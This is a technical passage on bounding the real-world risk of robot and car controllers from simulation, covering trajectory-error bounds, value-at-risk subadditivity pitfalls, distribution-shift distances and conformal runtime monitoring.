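For the twenty invented runs of the car, the value-at-risk at 0.9 was −5 centimetres and the conditional value-at-risk was 2. If the real car stays within 3 centimetres of the simulated one, its value-at-risk is at most −2 and its conditional value-at-risk at most 5. The real car's value-at-risk is at most 0, and therefore safe, for any $\Delta$ up to 5 centimetres.

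The same inequality bounds the worst-case risk. If $\mathcal S$ contains every system whose runs stay within $\Delta$ of the nominal ones, no system in $\mathcal S$ has a risk above $R(-\rho(X))+\Delta$. A system that passes exactly $\Delta$ closer to the wall in every run has exactly this risk, so no tighter bound is possible using $\Delta$ alone. The bound may still be far above the risk of a particular real system.

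The failure rate isn't translation-invariant, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Yet the inequality for single runs still gives something useful:

$$P\big(\rho(\overline X)\ge 0\big)\;\ge\;P\big(\rho(X)\ge\Delta\big).$$

The engineer counts a simulated run as a success only if it clears the limit by at least $\Delta$. With $\Delta=5$ centimetres, 18 of the 20 runs pass.

If 50,000 simulated runs give an upper bound on the nominal risk with 95% confidence, adding $\Delta$ gives an upper bound on the real risk with the same confidence, because $\Delta$ is a fixed number, not an estimate. The method needs no real runs, provided that $\Delta$ is a valid bound.

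### Ranking controllers

The argument works equally well with the two systems exchanged, so the real risk can't be more than $\Delta$ below the nominal risk either. Cleaveland and colleagues draw a corollary about choosing between controllers. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the nominal risks of controllers $A$ and $B$, with bars for the perturbed system. If $A$ is safer on the nominal system by at least $2\Delta$, then

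$$\overline R_A\;\le\;R_A+\Delta\;\le\;R_B-\Delta\;\le\;\overline R_B ,$$

and $A$ is at least as safe on the perturbed system.

Suppose $A$ has a nominal risk of −20 centimetres and $B$ has one of −12. With $\Delta=3$, $A$'s real risk is at most −17 and $B$'s is at least −15, so $A$ certainly has the lower real risk. With $\Delta=5$, $A$'s real risk could be −15 and $B$'s −17, reversing the order.

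This is less demanding than certifying either controller, since the ranking can hold even if both are unsafe. But $\Delta$ has to bound the trajectory errors of both controllers. If those errors have different bounds, the required lead is the sum of the two bounds. A controller that scores well in simulation because of a flaw in the simulator will probably have a large trajectory error on the real machine, as the four-legged robot's best simulated gait did. An engineer who measures $\Delta$ only on the more cautious controller would miss that error. When the nominal risks are estimated from samples, the comparison needs an upper bound on the risk of $A$ and a lower bound on the risk of $B$, so the lead has to be larger still.

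### Timed requirements

The theorem extends to signal temporal logic, the formal language for timed requirements, because of how its operators combine robustness values. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over a time window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" flips the sign. "Until" combines minima and maxima. If each number in a list changes by at most $\Delta$, so do the list's minimum and maximum. Applying this reasoning at each operator, from the basic conditions outwards, shows that the robustness value of the whole formula changes by at most $\Delta$, however deeply the formula is nested.

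This requires the basic conditions to behave like signed distances. If a condition uses a function that can change up to $L$ times as fast as the position, its bound becomes $L\Delta$.

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) had earlier defined the underlying risk as $R$ applied to the negative of the distance from a run to the nearest run that violates the formula. A value-at-risk of −1 at level 0.9 then means that 90% of runs would tolerate any deviation smaller than 1. This distance is hard to compute, so the paper replaces it with the computable robustness value. The robustness value never exceeds the distance and $R$ is monotone, so the replacement never understates the risk.

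The trajectory error also counts delay, even when the requirement doesn't depend on timing. Suppose the real car follows the simulated path but runs 1% slower than the simulated 2.4 metres per second. After seven seconds it is 17 centimetres behind. If the task is to reach the end of the hallway within seven seconds, and the simulated car arrives with 10 centimetres to spare, the real car fails. The bound allows for this failure because a $\Delta$ of 17 centimetres exceeds the 10-centimetre margin. If the task is only to avoid the walls, the bound still adds 17 centimetres to the risk, although the delay brings the car no closer to a wall.

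Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the distance a matter of choice. Lindemann, one of the authors of the 2022 paper, also worked on this one. Its theorems allow any distance $d$ between runs and any performance function $C$ for which

$$|C(y_1)-C(y_2)|\le H\,d(y_1,y_2)^{\gamma}$$

for some constants $H$ and $\gamma$. One option is the Skorokhod distance, which can stretch or squeeze time to line up two runs. On a simple simulated car, with 3,000 pairs, the bound that should cover 95% of the distances was 0.712 for the ordinary trajectory error and 0.662 for the Skorokhod distance. That is a reduction of 7%, so timing was only a small part of the difference there.

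### Lipschitz bounds

One way to find $\Delta$ is to follow the error from step to step. Write the nominal closed loop, with its controller and sensor included, as $x(t+1)=F(x(t))$ and the perturbed one as $\bar x(t+1)=\overline F(\bar x(t))$, with the same disturbances in both. Then

$$\|\bar x(t+1)-x(t+1)\|\;\le\;\|\overline F(\bar x(t))-F(\bar x(t))\|+\|F(\bar x(t))-F(x(t))\| .$$

The first distance on the right is the model error over a single step. The second arises because the two runs no longer start the step from the same place. If the model error is at most $c$, and the nominal loop never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor $a$ (its Lipschitz constant), the trajectory error obeys

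$$\Delta(t+1)=a\,\Delta(t)+c,\qquad \Delta(0)=0 .$$

Everything depends on whether $a$ is above or below 1. With $c=0.01$, the recursion gives:

| Factor $a$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.0999 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 78.9 |

For $a=0.9$ the error bound approaches 0.1 but never reaches it, while for $a=1.1$ it grows exponentially. Suppose distances are in metres, the car takes ten steps a second, and the model error is one centimetre per step. With $a=1.1$, the bound exceeds a 15-centimetre margin within the first second and reaches about 11.6 metres after five seconds.

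The real car need not do anything of the sort. The constant $a$ describes the worst pair of states and the worst direction, and it usually comes from multiplying and adding separate constants for the motion, the controller and the sensor:

$$a=L_x+L_u\,K\,L_g .$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_u$ bound how strongly the next state responds to the current state and to the command, $K$ bounds how strongly the command responds to the sensor reading, and $L_g$ bounds how strongly the reading responds to the state. The formula uses only the size of each response, not its direction, so a controller that corrects an error counts the same as one that makes it worse.

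With the controller $u=-0.2\,x$, the unstable system $x(t+1)=1.1\,x(t)+u(t)$ multiplies the difference between two trajectories by 0.9 at each step. Bounding the system and controller separately gives a growth factor of $a=1.1+0.2=1.3$ instead. With a model error of 0.01 per step, the true trajectory error stays below 0.1, but the bound after 50 steps is about 16,600.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) address this loss in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. They note that summarising a neural network by one global Lipschitz constant keeps the computation small even for very deep networks, but discards information about how the network and the plant interact. The alternative is a matrix condition that includes every layer and grows with the total number of neurons. Their method keeps some of the information about the interaction, using matrix conditions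 whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers. It applies to linear plants with a feedforward network in the loop and allows for unmodelled dynamics.

The result is an incremental gain. For two runs from the same start, with outputs $e,e'$ and disturbances $d,d'$, it limits the sum of squared differences:

$$\sum_{k}\|e_k-e'_k\|^2\le\gamma\sum_{k}\|d_k-d'_k\|^2 .$$

If the output is the state, this also bounds the trajectory error, since no single term exceeds the sum. For the scalar loop with factor 0.9, the smallest valid $\sqrt\gamma$ is 10. A constant model error of 0.01 over 50 steps then gives $\Delta\le 10\times0.01\times\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.71, which is seven times the true error. The bound is still usable, and it grows with the square root of time instead of exponentially.

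### Incremental stability

A bound that doesn't grow with time requires the closed loop to forget its errors. Cleaveland and colleagues use a property called incremental input-to-state stability. It holds if any two runs satisfy

$$\|\bar x(t)-x(t)\|\le\beta\big(\|\bar x(0)-x(0)\|,\,t\big)+\kappa\Big(\sup_{k<t}\|\bar d(k)-d(k)\|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero as time passes and $\kappa$ is a function that starts at zero and grows with the difference in disturbances. The idea is to write the model error as an extra disturbance on the nominal system. Paired runs start in the same state, so $\beta$ contributes nothing, and $\Delta=\kappa(c)$ for a model error of at most $c$. Time has dropped out.

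For the scalar loop, $\beta(r,t)=0.9^t\,r$ and $\kappa(c)=c/(1-0.9)=10c$, so a model error of 0.01 gives $\Delta=0.1$ for a run of any length. The inequality also bounds the effect of an error in the real robot's starting position. If the engineer places the robot 20 centimetres off, that error contributes at most 7 centimetres after ten steps and a millimetre after fifty.

Proving the property is the hard part. The usual tool is an incremental Lyapunov function, a kind of energy assigned to a pair of states that is zero when the states coincide and falls at every step unless the inputs differ. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to be such a function for a system with unknown equations. The method imposes the Lyapunov conditions at sampled data points, then checks a further condition that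 guarantees they hold everywhere. One demonstration compares two runs of a simulated DC motor with slightly different input voltages. The method establishes the property for a system that already has it, but the car would need a neural controller that gives it the property. The paper leaves designing such a controller to future work.

The car's fixed throttle and its LiDAR cause two further problems. With a fixed throttle, nothing corrects an error in the car's position along the hallway. A real car that is 1% slow keeps falling further behind, so the car's full state can't be incrementally stable. A LiDAR ray that hits a corner measures a short distance, but one that just misses it travels on to a distant wall. A tiny change in the car's position can therefore make a reading jump, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. In their experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues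 instead estimated the closeness of the two systems from data.

### Trajectory errors that vary from run to run

Data suggest a different kind of bound. If a LiDAR fault throws the car off by half a metre in one run out of twenty and by two centimetres in the rest, a fixed $\Delta$ has to be half a metre. The second theorem in the 2022 paper uses the whole distribution of the trajectory error,

$$\Gamma=\sup_t\|\overline X(t)-X(t)\| ,$$

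which is now a random quantity. In each outcome, $-\rho(\overline X)\le-\rho(X)+\Gamma$, for the same reason as before. If the risk measure is monotone and subadditive, then

$$R\big(-\rho(\overline X)\big)\le R\big(-\rho(X)+\Gamma\big)\le R\big(-\rho(X)\big)+R(\Gamma).$$

For the faulty LiDAR, the conditional value-at-risk of $\Gamma$ at 0.9 is the average error over the worst tenth of runs. Half of those runs have an error of 50 centimetres and half have an error of 2 centimetres, so the penalty is 26 centimetres instead of 50. With the average over all runs as the risk measure, the penalty is 4.4 centimetres.

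Conditional value-at-risk is subadditive because it is the highest average cost over any selection of a share $1-\tau$ of the runs. When two costs are added, the conditional value-at-risk of the sum is its average over the runs where the sum is largest. That average equals the sum of the two costs' averages over the same runs, and neither of these can exceed that cost's own conditional value-at-risk.

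### Why the sum fails for value-at-risk

Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that value-at-risk is not subadditive, but their case studies still apply the second theorem to it. The theorem doesn't support the resulting bounds, and a small example shows that such a bound can fail badly.

A simulated robot might stay half a metre inside its limit in 92% of runs and exceed it by half a metre in the other 8%. On the real floor, a fault moves the robot one metre towards the limit in a separate 8% of runs. At level 0.9, the nominal value-at-risk is −0.5 and that of the trajectory error is 0, so the formula gives a real value-at-risk of at most −0.5, which is comfortably safe. But the real robot exceeds the limit by half a metre in 16% of runs, so its value-at-risk is actually 0.5.

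The inequality can also fail when costs don't jump between two values. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives a pair of losses for which it fails at every level. At one level, each loss has a value-at-risk of 98, so the inequality would limit the value-at-risk of their sum to 196, but it is about 203. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that whether the inequality holds depends on the joint distribution of the losses, so it may well hold in a given case. According to *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025), it holds at every level only if the losses are comonotonic, which means that they rise and fall together. Here, the trajectory error would have to be largest in exactly the runs that were already closest to failure in simulation, and nothing about reflective metal makes that likely. The bounds that Cleaveland and colleagues report for value-at-risk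 may still be correct, but the theorem doesn't prove them.

Qin and colleagues repeat the problem in another form. They generalise the theorem to $R(-C(Y_2))\le R(-C(Y_1))+Hr$, where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the trajectories of the two systems and $r$ bounds the risk of the distance between them. They mistakenly list value-at-risk among the measures that meet the theorem's conditions.

The repair is to use stricter levels on the right-hand side. For any two costs and any levels $b_1$ and $b_2$ with $b_1+b_2>1$,

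$$\mathrm{VaR}_{b_1+b_2-1}(Z_1+Z_2)\;\le\;\mathrm{VaR}_{b_1}(Z_1)+\mathrm{VaR}_{b_2}(Z_2).$$

This holds because $Z_1$ exceeds its value-at-risk in at most a share $1-b_1$ of runs, and $Z_2$ in at most a share $1-b_2$. Even if these runs never overlap, both costs stay within their values-at-risk in at least a share $b_1+b_2-1$ of runs. In those runs, $Z_1+Z_2$ is at most the sum of the two values-at-risk.

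To cover the real system at level 0.9, the engineer could use 0.95 for both the nominal cost and the trajectory error. For the robot with the half-metre margin, this gives $0.5+1=1.5$, which is valid but high. Using 0.92 for the nominal cost and 0.98 for the trajectory error gives $-0.5+1=0.5$, which is the true value. An engineer who tries several pairs of levels on the same data needs to correct for doing so, just as when choosing among controllers.

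*Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) gives a general family of inequalities that includes both the repair and the subadditivity of conditional value-at-risk as special cases. It traces the two-variable problem to Makarov (1981). For two costs, it shows that the best bound in the family is exact, so the bound can't be improved without knowing how the costs depend on each other.

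Qin and colleagues also prove a version of the repair stated in probabilities, which their mistake about value-at-risk does not affect. If 95% of simulated runs have a margin of at least 20 centimetres, and in 97% of pairs the simulated and real runs stay within 15 centimetres of each other, then at least 92% of real runs have a margin of at least 5 centimetres, because the two failure shares, 5% and 3%, add up to 8%.

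### The pairing problem

The random error $\Gamma$ compares two runs, so its distribution depends on how the engineer pairs them. Pairing is easy with two simulators because the same random seed can give both runs the same starting position and sensor noise. Any remaining difference then comes from the models.

Without shared disturbances, even identical systems look far apart. Qin and colleagues consider two independent draws from the same uniform distribution on an interval of length $\ell$. The probability that they land within $\varepsilon$ of each other is

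$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\ell}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\ell^2}.$$

If the car's position varies over one metre, two independent runs of the same car end up within 5 centimetres of each other less than 10% of the time. The value-at-risk of their distance at 0.9 is 68 centimetres, even though the true risk verification gap is zero. A bound based on pairs of independent runs is still valid for measures like conditional value-at-risk, since these depend only on the distribution of each cost and not on the pairing, but it is so loose that almost no controller would pass.

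A physical robot can't replay the simulator's random disturbances. An engineer can place the car within about a centimetre of the simulated starting position, but can't make the real LiDAR produce a chosen sequence of errors or make the car slip at a chosen moment. The engineer could instead feed recorded disturbances into the simulator, but only those that an instrument can record and the model accepts as input. Reflections, for example, are excluded because the corridor simulator has no input for them.

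A more basic weakness is that estimating $\Gamma$ requires runs of the real system, and the engineer could use the robustness values of those runs to estimate the real risk directly. Cleaveland and colleagues concede this, and also that paired runs are difficult to obtain.

Bounding value-at-risk through $\Gamma$ never reduces the number of real runs needed. A direct bound at $\tau=0.9$ with 95% confidence needs 29 of them. The repaired inequality needs at least 72 pairs with levels of 0.95 and an error rate of 2.5% for each of the two estimates. The engineer can bring the number of pairs closer to 29 by running many more simulations and using a nominal level close to 1, but can never bring it below 29. Qin and colleagues suggest that a large stock of old simulations and a small number of runs of the modified system could together be enough. For a bound on value-at-risk that assumes nothing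 about the distributions, the runs of the modified system would be enough without the simulations.

Conditional value-at-risk leaves more room for improvement, because its bound depends on a ceiling for the quantity being bounded. With 1,000 runs and $\tau=0.9$, that ceiling gets 39% of the weight in the average. Suppose the cost can reach 30 centimetres but some physical limit keeps the trajectory error below 5. The ceiling then adds about 2 centimetres to the bound on $\Gamma$, compared with about 12 in a direct bound on the cost, a difference that comes entirely from knowing the physical limit.

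An engineer can bound the real performance of a controller that has never run on the real system. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, assume that a safe baseline controller already runs there and chooses its commands at random with known probabilities. They reweight its recorded runs to resemble those of a new controller trained in simulation. If the baseline chose a command with probability 0.5 and the new controller would have chosen it with probability 0.6, the weight of everything that follows in that run is multiplied by 1.2. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new controller's average real cost, and they use a statistical test to determine whether that cost is low enough. The test remains valid however often the engineer checks it as data arrive. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, though controllers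 trained in it may need more real data to pass.

This method bounds only the average of a discounted cost, not its tail. It also assumes a known upper bound on the weights, and each weight is the product of the ratios at all steps so far. If all 70 commands in a seven-second run had a ratio of 1.2, the weight would reach about 350,000. The new controller therefore has to stay close to the baseline, and Tangri and Calliess add a penalty to its training to keep it there.

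### From two simulators to a physical machine

Cleaveland and colleagues name the sim-to-real gap as future work, but their theorems already apply to it. A physical car is a perturbed system, so the bound holds if its runs stay within $\Delta$ of the simulated ones. Cleaveland and colleagues left open how to obtain $\Delta$ when the system's equations are unknown, or the distribution of $\Gamma$ when nobody can repeat the disturbances.

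Some later work compares the system and its model one step at a time instead of over long paired runs. This is practical on hardware because the engineer can restart the model from the robot's measured state after every step. Akella and colleagues do this even when the robot and the model have different kinds of state, as with a quadruped modeled as a unicycle with a position and a heading. One map reduces the quadruped's state to the unicycle's, and another turns the unicycle's commands into commands for the quadruped. Sangeerth and colleagues give each coordinate of the state its own gap function, though their problem statement uses a random high-fidelity simulator in place of the real world.

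A one-step bound is the constant $c$ in the Lipschitz recursion, and the factor $a$ depends only on the nominal loop, which the engineer knows. In principle, the two together give a $\Delta$ for the physical machine without any paired runs, provided two conditions hold. First, the comparison must include the sensor, so the simulator has to compute its own scan and command from the measured state instead of copying the real command. Otherwise $c$ does not account for the reflections. Second, $a$ must be below 1, or only slightly above it for short runs, because otherwise a one-step error of a centimetre would grow to metres in the recursion.

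Other work compares the probability distributions of the runs instead of measuring the distance between runs. This removes the pairing problem, since two identical systems have identical distributions however their runs are drawn. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes a known limit on how much the distribution has changed, and tests the method on a simulated Franka robot arm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) takes the same approach to bound the error of a predicted robustness value.

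Qin and colleagues argue against using divergences between distributions. If one system always stays at 0 and another always stays at one millimetre, their trajectory error is one millimetre, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite. A harmless offset can therefore make a bound based on this divergence useless. They also object that two identical systems can have a divergence of zero while their independent runs lie far apart. This objection is weaker, at least for risk, because identical systems have identical risk, so zero is the right answer.

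## Bounding risk by the shift in the distribution of outcomes

An engineer can bound the real risk without paired runs by assuming that the distribution of real costs lies within a stated distance of the simulated one. The distributions within that distance form a set that statisticians call a ball, and the bound is the highest risk of any distribution in it. But someone has to supply the distance, and it usually has to be very small.

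### Value-at-risk at a stricter level

Let $F_{\text{sim}}(z)$ be the share of simulated runs with a cost of at most $z$, and $F_{\text{real}}(z)$ the same share for real runs. Vincent and colleagues measure the shift by the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and assume a limit $s$ on it:

$$\sup_z\,\big[F_{\text{sim}}(z)-F_{\text{real}}(z)\big]\le s .$$

The distance is one-sided because only increases in cost from simulation to reality do harm. It is zero if no cost is higher in reality than in simulation.

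Let $z$ be the simulated value-at-risk at level $\tau+s$. At least a share $\tau+s$ of simulated runs cost no more than $z$, so at least a share $\tau$ of real runs do too. Therefore

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z_{\text{real}})\le \mathrm{VaR}_{\tau+s}(Z_{\text{sim}}).$$

The engineer pays for the shift by looking further into the simulated tail, which takes more runs. For a real value-at-risk at 0.95, the earlier run-count rule gives these minimums at 95% confidence:

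| Allowed shift $s$ | Level needed in simulation | Fewest simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.045 | 0.995 | 598 |
| 0.049 | 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05 | 1 | no number is enough |

At $s=0.05$ the bound would be the highest cost the simulator can produce, which cannot be determined from a finite sample. Above 0.05, even knowing that maximum would not give a bound, because more than 5% of real runs could have any cost.

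### What happens if nobody allows for the shift

Suppose a robot's controller fails in 1% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones, and an engineer runs 59 simulations. With probability $0.99^{59}$, or 55%, none of them fails. The usual formula then gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 4.95% on the failure probability, which is below the real robot's 5%. The procedure therefore gives a correct bound for the real robot only 45% of the time.

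Vincent and colleagues derive this loss for each of their bounds. Write $\mathrm{Bin}(m;N,p)$ for the probability of at most $m$ successes in $N$ trials, each with success probability $p$. A bound with error rate $\delta$ in simulation has an error rate on the real system of at most

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{VaR:}\quad & 1-\mathrm{Bin}(k-1;N,\tau+s),\\
\text{CVaR and mean:}\quad & e^{-2N(\varepsilon-s)^2},\\
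\text{failure probability:}\quad & \mathrm{Bin}(k_s-1;N,q_{\text{sim}}).
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $k$ is the rank of the simulated cost used as the bound. In the second, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ as before, and the formula holds for shifts up to $\sqrt{\ln(1/(2\delta))/(2N)}$. In the third, $q_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated failure probability and $k_s$ is the smallest $k$ with $\mathrm{Bin}(k;N,q_{\text{sim}}+s)\ge\delta$.

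With 1,000 runs, a shift of 0.02 cuts the guaranteed confidence of a CVaR bound from 95% to about 50%. More simulation makes matters worse. For value-at-risk at 0.95 and a shift of 0.04, the guaranteed confidence is 45% with 59 runs and practically zero with 1,000. The larger sample pins down the simulated value-at-risk more precisely, and that is the wrong number. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and robustness, but they advise against using a sloppier bound to gain robustness. Their remedy is to build the shift in:

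- For value-at-risk, use the level $\tau+s$.
- For conditional value-at-risk and the mean, replace $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon+s$ in the earlier formula.
- For the failure probability, add $s$ to the ordinary bound.

The rules for value-at-risk and failure probability agree. With $s=0.04$, 299 runs without a failure bound the failure probability by 1% plus 4%, so the real controller succeeds at least 95% of the time.

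Vincent and colleagues tested the formulas only between simulations, by changing the spread of a simulated robot's starting state. The bounds held, but in one test the guarantee was pessimistic because a narrower spread shifted the distribution while making the bound more reliable. The single number $s$ does not indicate where in the distribution the shift occurs, so the formula has to assume the worst place.

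### Conditional value-at-risk needs a ceiling or another distance

For conditional value-at-risk, the shift $s$ moves that share of the probability to the ceiling $b$, as the sampling error $\varepsilon$ did in the earlier formula. If the twenty invented runs of the car are the whole simulated distribution and $b=30$ centimetres, the simulated conditional value-at-risk at $\tau=0.9$ is 2. With $s=0.04$, the worst tenth consists of 4% at the ceiling, 5% at 6 and 1% at −2, so the bound is 14.8. The same shift raises the mean much less, from −14.6 to −12.4.

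*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives the same result as a weighted average. In the notation used here,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z_{\text{real}})\le \frac{s}{1-\tau}\,b+\Big(1-\frac{s}{1-\tau}\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau+s}(Z_{\text{sim}}).$$

Once $s$ reaches $1-\tau$, only the ceiling remains. Extra runs do not reduce the ceiling's weight below $s/(1-\tau)$, which is 40% in the example.

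Without a ceiling on the cost, even a tiny shift in the distribution can greatly change the conditional value-at-risk. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) constructs two distributions that show this. In the first, the cost is always zero. In the second, the cost takes a single positive value with probability $s$ and is otherwise zero. If the only limit is that the root-mean-square cost is at most 30 centimetres, then with $s=0.01$ that value can be 3 metres, which raises the conditional value-at-risk at 0.9 from 0 to 30 centimetres. The effect shrinks only with the square root of $s$, so a shift a hundred times smaller still has a tenth of the effect.

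The Wasserstein distance avoids the ceiling by counting how far costs move as well as how many of them do. For two equally large sets of costs, one sorts both sets, pairs them by rank and averages the absolute differences. No run needs a partner in advance. If the result is $w$, then

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z_{\text{real}})-\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z_{\text{sim}})\big|\le\frac{w}{1-\tau},$$

as *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) states. The conditional value-at-risk averages only the worst $1-\tau$ of the ranks, and in the worst case all the movement happens there. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that the worst distribution in the ball reaches this limit. At $\tau=0.9$, an average difference of half a centimetre can therefore raise the risk by five.

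Which kind of distance gives the tighter bound depends on the fault. In one version of the real car, every run passes one centimetre closer to the wall. In another, the safest run becomes a head-on crash and the other nineteen are unchanged. The table gives the actual risk at $\tau=0.9$ and the best bound from each kind of distance, both in centimetres. Bounds above the ceiling of 30 are cut to 30.

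| | Every run 1 cm closer: VaR | CVaR | One run becomes a crash: VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | −4 | 3 | −2 | 18 |
| Trajectory error ($\Delta=1$; at least 54) | −4 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov ($s=0.1$; 0.05) | 6 | 30 | −2 | 18 |
| Wasserstein ($w=1$; 2.7) | 12 | 12 | 29 | 29 |

A fixed bound on trajectory error is exact for the small uniform offset and useless for the rare disaster. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does the reverse, because it treats a run that is a centimetre worse much like a run that hits the wall. Qin and colleagues illustrated this weakness with their one-millimetre offset. The Wasserstein distance is never exact here, and in the second case it barely improves on the ceiling. (Its value-at-risk column follows from its conditional value-at-risk column, since value-at-risk is never the larger of the two.) An engineer who doesn't know the kind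 of fault in advance therefore doesn't know which distance to use.

### Conditional value-at-risk as a worst-case average

Conditional value-at-risk already contains a ball of distributions. Suppose an adversary may reweight the simulated runs, multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor between 0 and $1/(1-\tau)$, as long as the total stays at one. To make the average cost as high as possible, the adversary gives the largest factor to the worst outcomes until the probability is used up. That happens after exactly a share $1-\tau$, so the highest average is

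$$\max_{0\le \ell\le 1/(1-\tau),\ \mathbb E[\ell]=1}\ \mathbb E_{\text{sim}}[\ell\, Z]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z_{\text{sim}}).$$

The factor $\ell$ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely an outcome is in reality as in simulation. If no outcome is more than ten times as likely, the real mean is at most the simulated conditional value-at-risk at 0.9. For the twenty runs, the simulated mean is −14.6 and the real mean is at most 2. Here the mean over the bad tail of the simulated system equals the mean of the worst system within the tenfold limit, although a tail mean and a worst-case mean generally differ.

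A cap $c$ on the ratio also bounds the other measures. Real failures are at most $c$ times as frequent as simulated ones, and the real value-at-risk at level $\tau$ is at most the simulated value-at-risk at level $1-(1-\tau)/c$. With $c=10$ and $\tau=0.95$, the simulated level is 0.995, which requires 598 runs.

For rare failures, a cap on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities is a much stronger assumption than a limit on their difference. If one simulated run in 10,000 fails, a cap of ten limits the real failure rate to one in 1,000, whereas a Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit of 0.04 allows a rate of 4.01%. Because the second bound adds the distance to the simulated rate, it can never guarantee a real rate below that distance. But the cap is much harder to justify, because a single real outcome that the simulator never produces makes the ratio infinite.

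### Small errors at every step

Engineers often know more about a single step than about a whole run, since one real run of the car provides data on 70 steps. The natural distance for single steps is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Total variation is never smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, so an upper bound on it can serve as $s$.

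Suppose that, from any state, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are within $\eta$ in total variation. One can then imagine drawing the two next states together so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\eta$. If they coincide, the next step starts from the same state in both systems and the argument repeats. The two runs are still identical after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$, so the failure probabilities differ by at most

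$$1-(1-\eta)^T\le T\eta .$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and 200 steps, the difference can be as large as 0.18. To keep it below 0.01, $\eta$ must be at most about 0.00005.

The limit of 0.18 is attainable, for example when the real system has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of a fault that the simulator omits and that always causes a crash. For milder errors the bound is very pessimistic, because it treats any divergence between the two systems as a failure, even if the controller corrects it a step later. The recursion for robust Markov decision processes accounts for such corrections but requires a calculation over every state.

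The step distance is also hard to keep small. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre affects the car's position at each step, and the simulator's average position is off by a small offset. For normally distributed noise, the total variation is about 0.4 times the offset divided by the standard deviation, so keeping it to 0.001 requires an offset of at most about 0.025 millimetres. With no noise, any offset gives a total variation of one.

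Part of this pessimism comes from combining the total variation from each step. Kullback–Leibler divergences also add over the steps, but for a small offset they grow with its square. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between whole runs is at most the square root of half the total divergence. For the same offset of 0.025 millimetres and 200 steps, this lowers the bound from 0.18 to 0.018. The improvement depends on noise to mask the offset. For the rare fault that the simulator leaves out, the divergence of the real system from the simulated one is infinite, so the method gives no useful bound.

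Likelihood ratios multiply across steps, so capping the total ratio at ten over 200 steps allows each next state to be only 1.2% more likely in reality than in simulation.

### Monitoring a run while it happens

The same idea can warn of trouble during a run. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. A neural network takes the first part of a run and predicts the rest, and a monitor computes the robustness value of the predicted run. For each of $K$ earlier runs, the error is the predicted robustness value minus the actual one. With $K=500$ and an allowed miss rate of $\delta=0.2$, the monitor sorts these errors and subtracts the 401st smallest from the new prediction. The actual robustness value will be at least that high with probability 80%, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

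*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* drops that proviso and assumes instead that the two distributions lie within $\epsilon$ in an f-divergence,

$$D_f=\int f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{sim}}}\right)p_{\text{sim}}\,dx ,$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Total variation is the case $f(z)=\tfrac12|z-1|$. Processing the data cannot increase such a divergence, so a limit for whole runs also holds for the prediction errors computed from them. For total variation, the level at which the monitor reads off its margin rises from $(1+1/K)(1-\delta)$ to $(1+1/K)(1-\delta+\epsilon)$. This is the value-at-risk bound again, applied to prediction errors. It stops working once $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$.

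The main test used a simulated swarm of five drones flying past 14 obstacles. The swarm's reference speed was 6 in the design-phase simulation and 5.9 in the "deployed" one, which was also simulated. The monitor used the first 50 time steps to predict whether one drone would stay clear of the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal by step 120. The estimated $\epsilon$ was 0.172, which moves the margin from the 401st to the 487th of the 500 sorted errors. Over 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, coverage with the larger margin centred above the 80% target, and the ordinary margin did worse.

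The guarantee held, but a change of under 2% in speed used up most of the 0.2 that the method can tolerate. In a simpler example with an F-16's altitude, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 3 feet to 3.5 gave an $\epsilon$ of 0.142. The estimate also depends on the requirement being checked. When that included communication between drones, the estimate was 0.140 for five drones, 0.077 for seven and 0.145 for ten.

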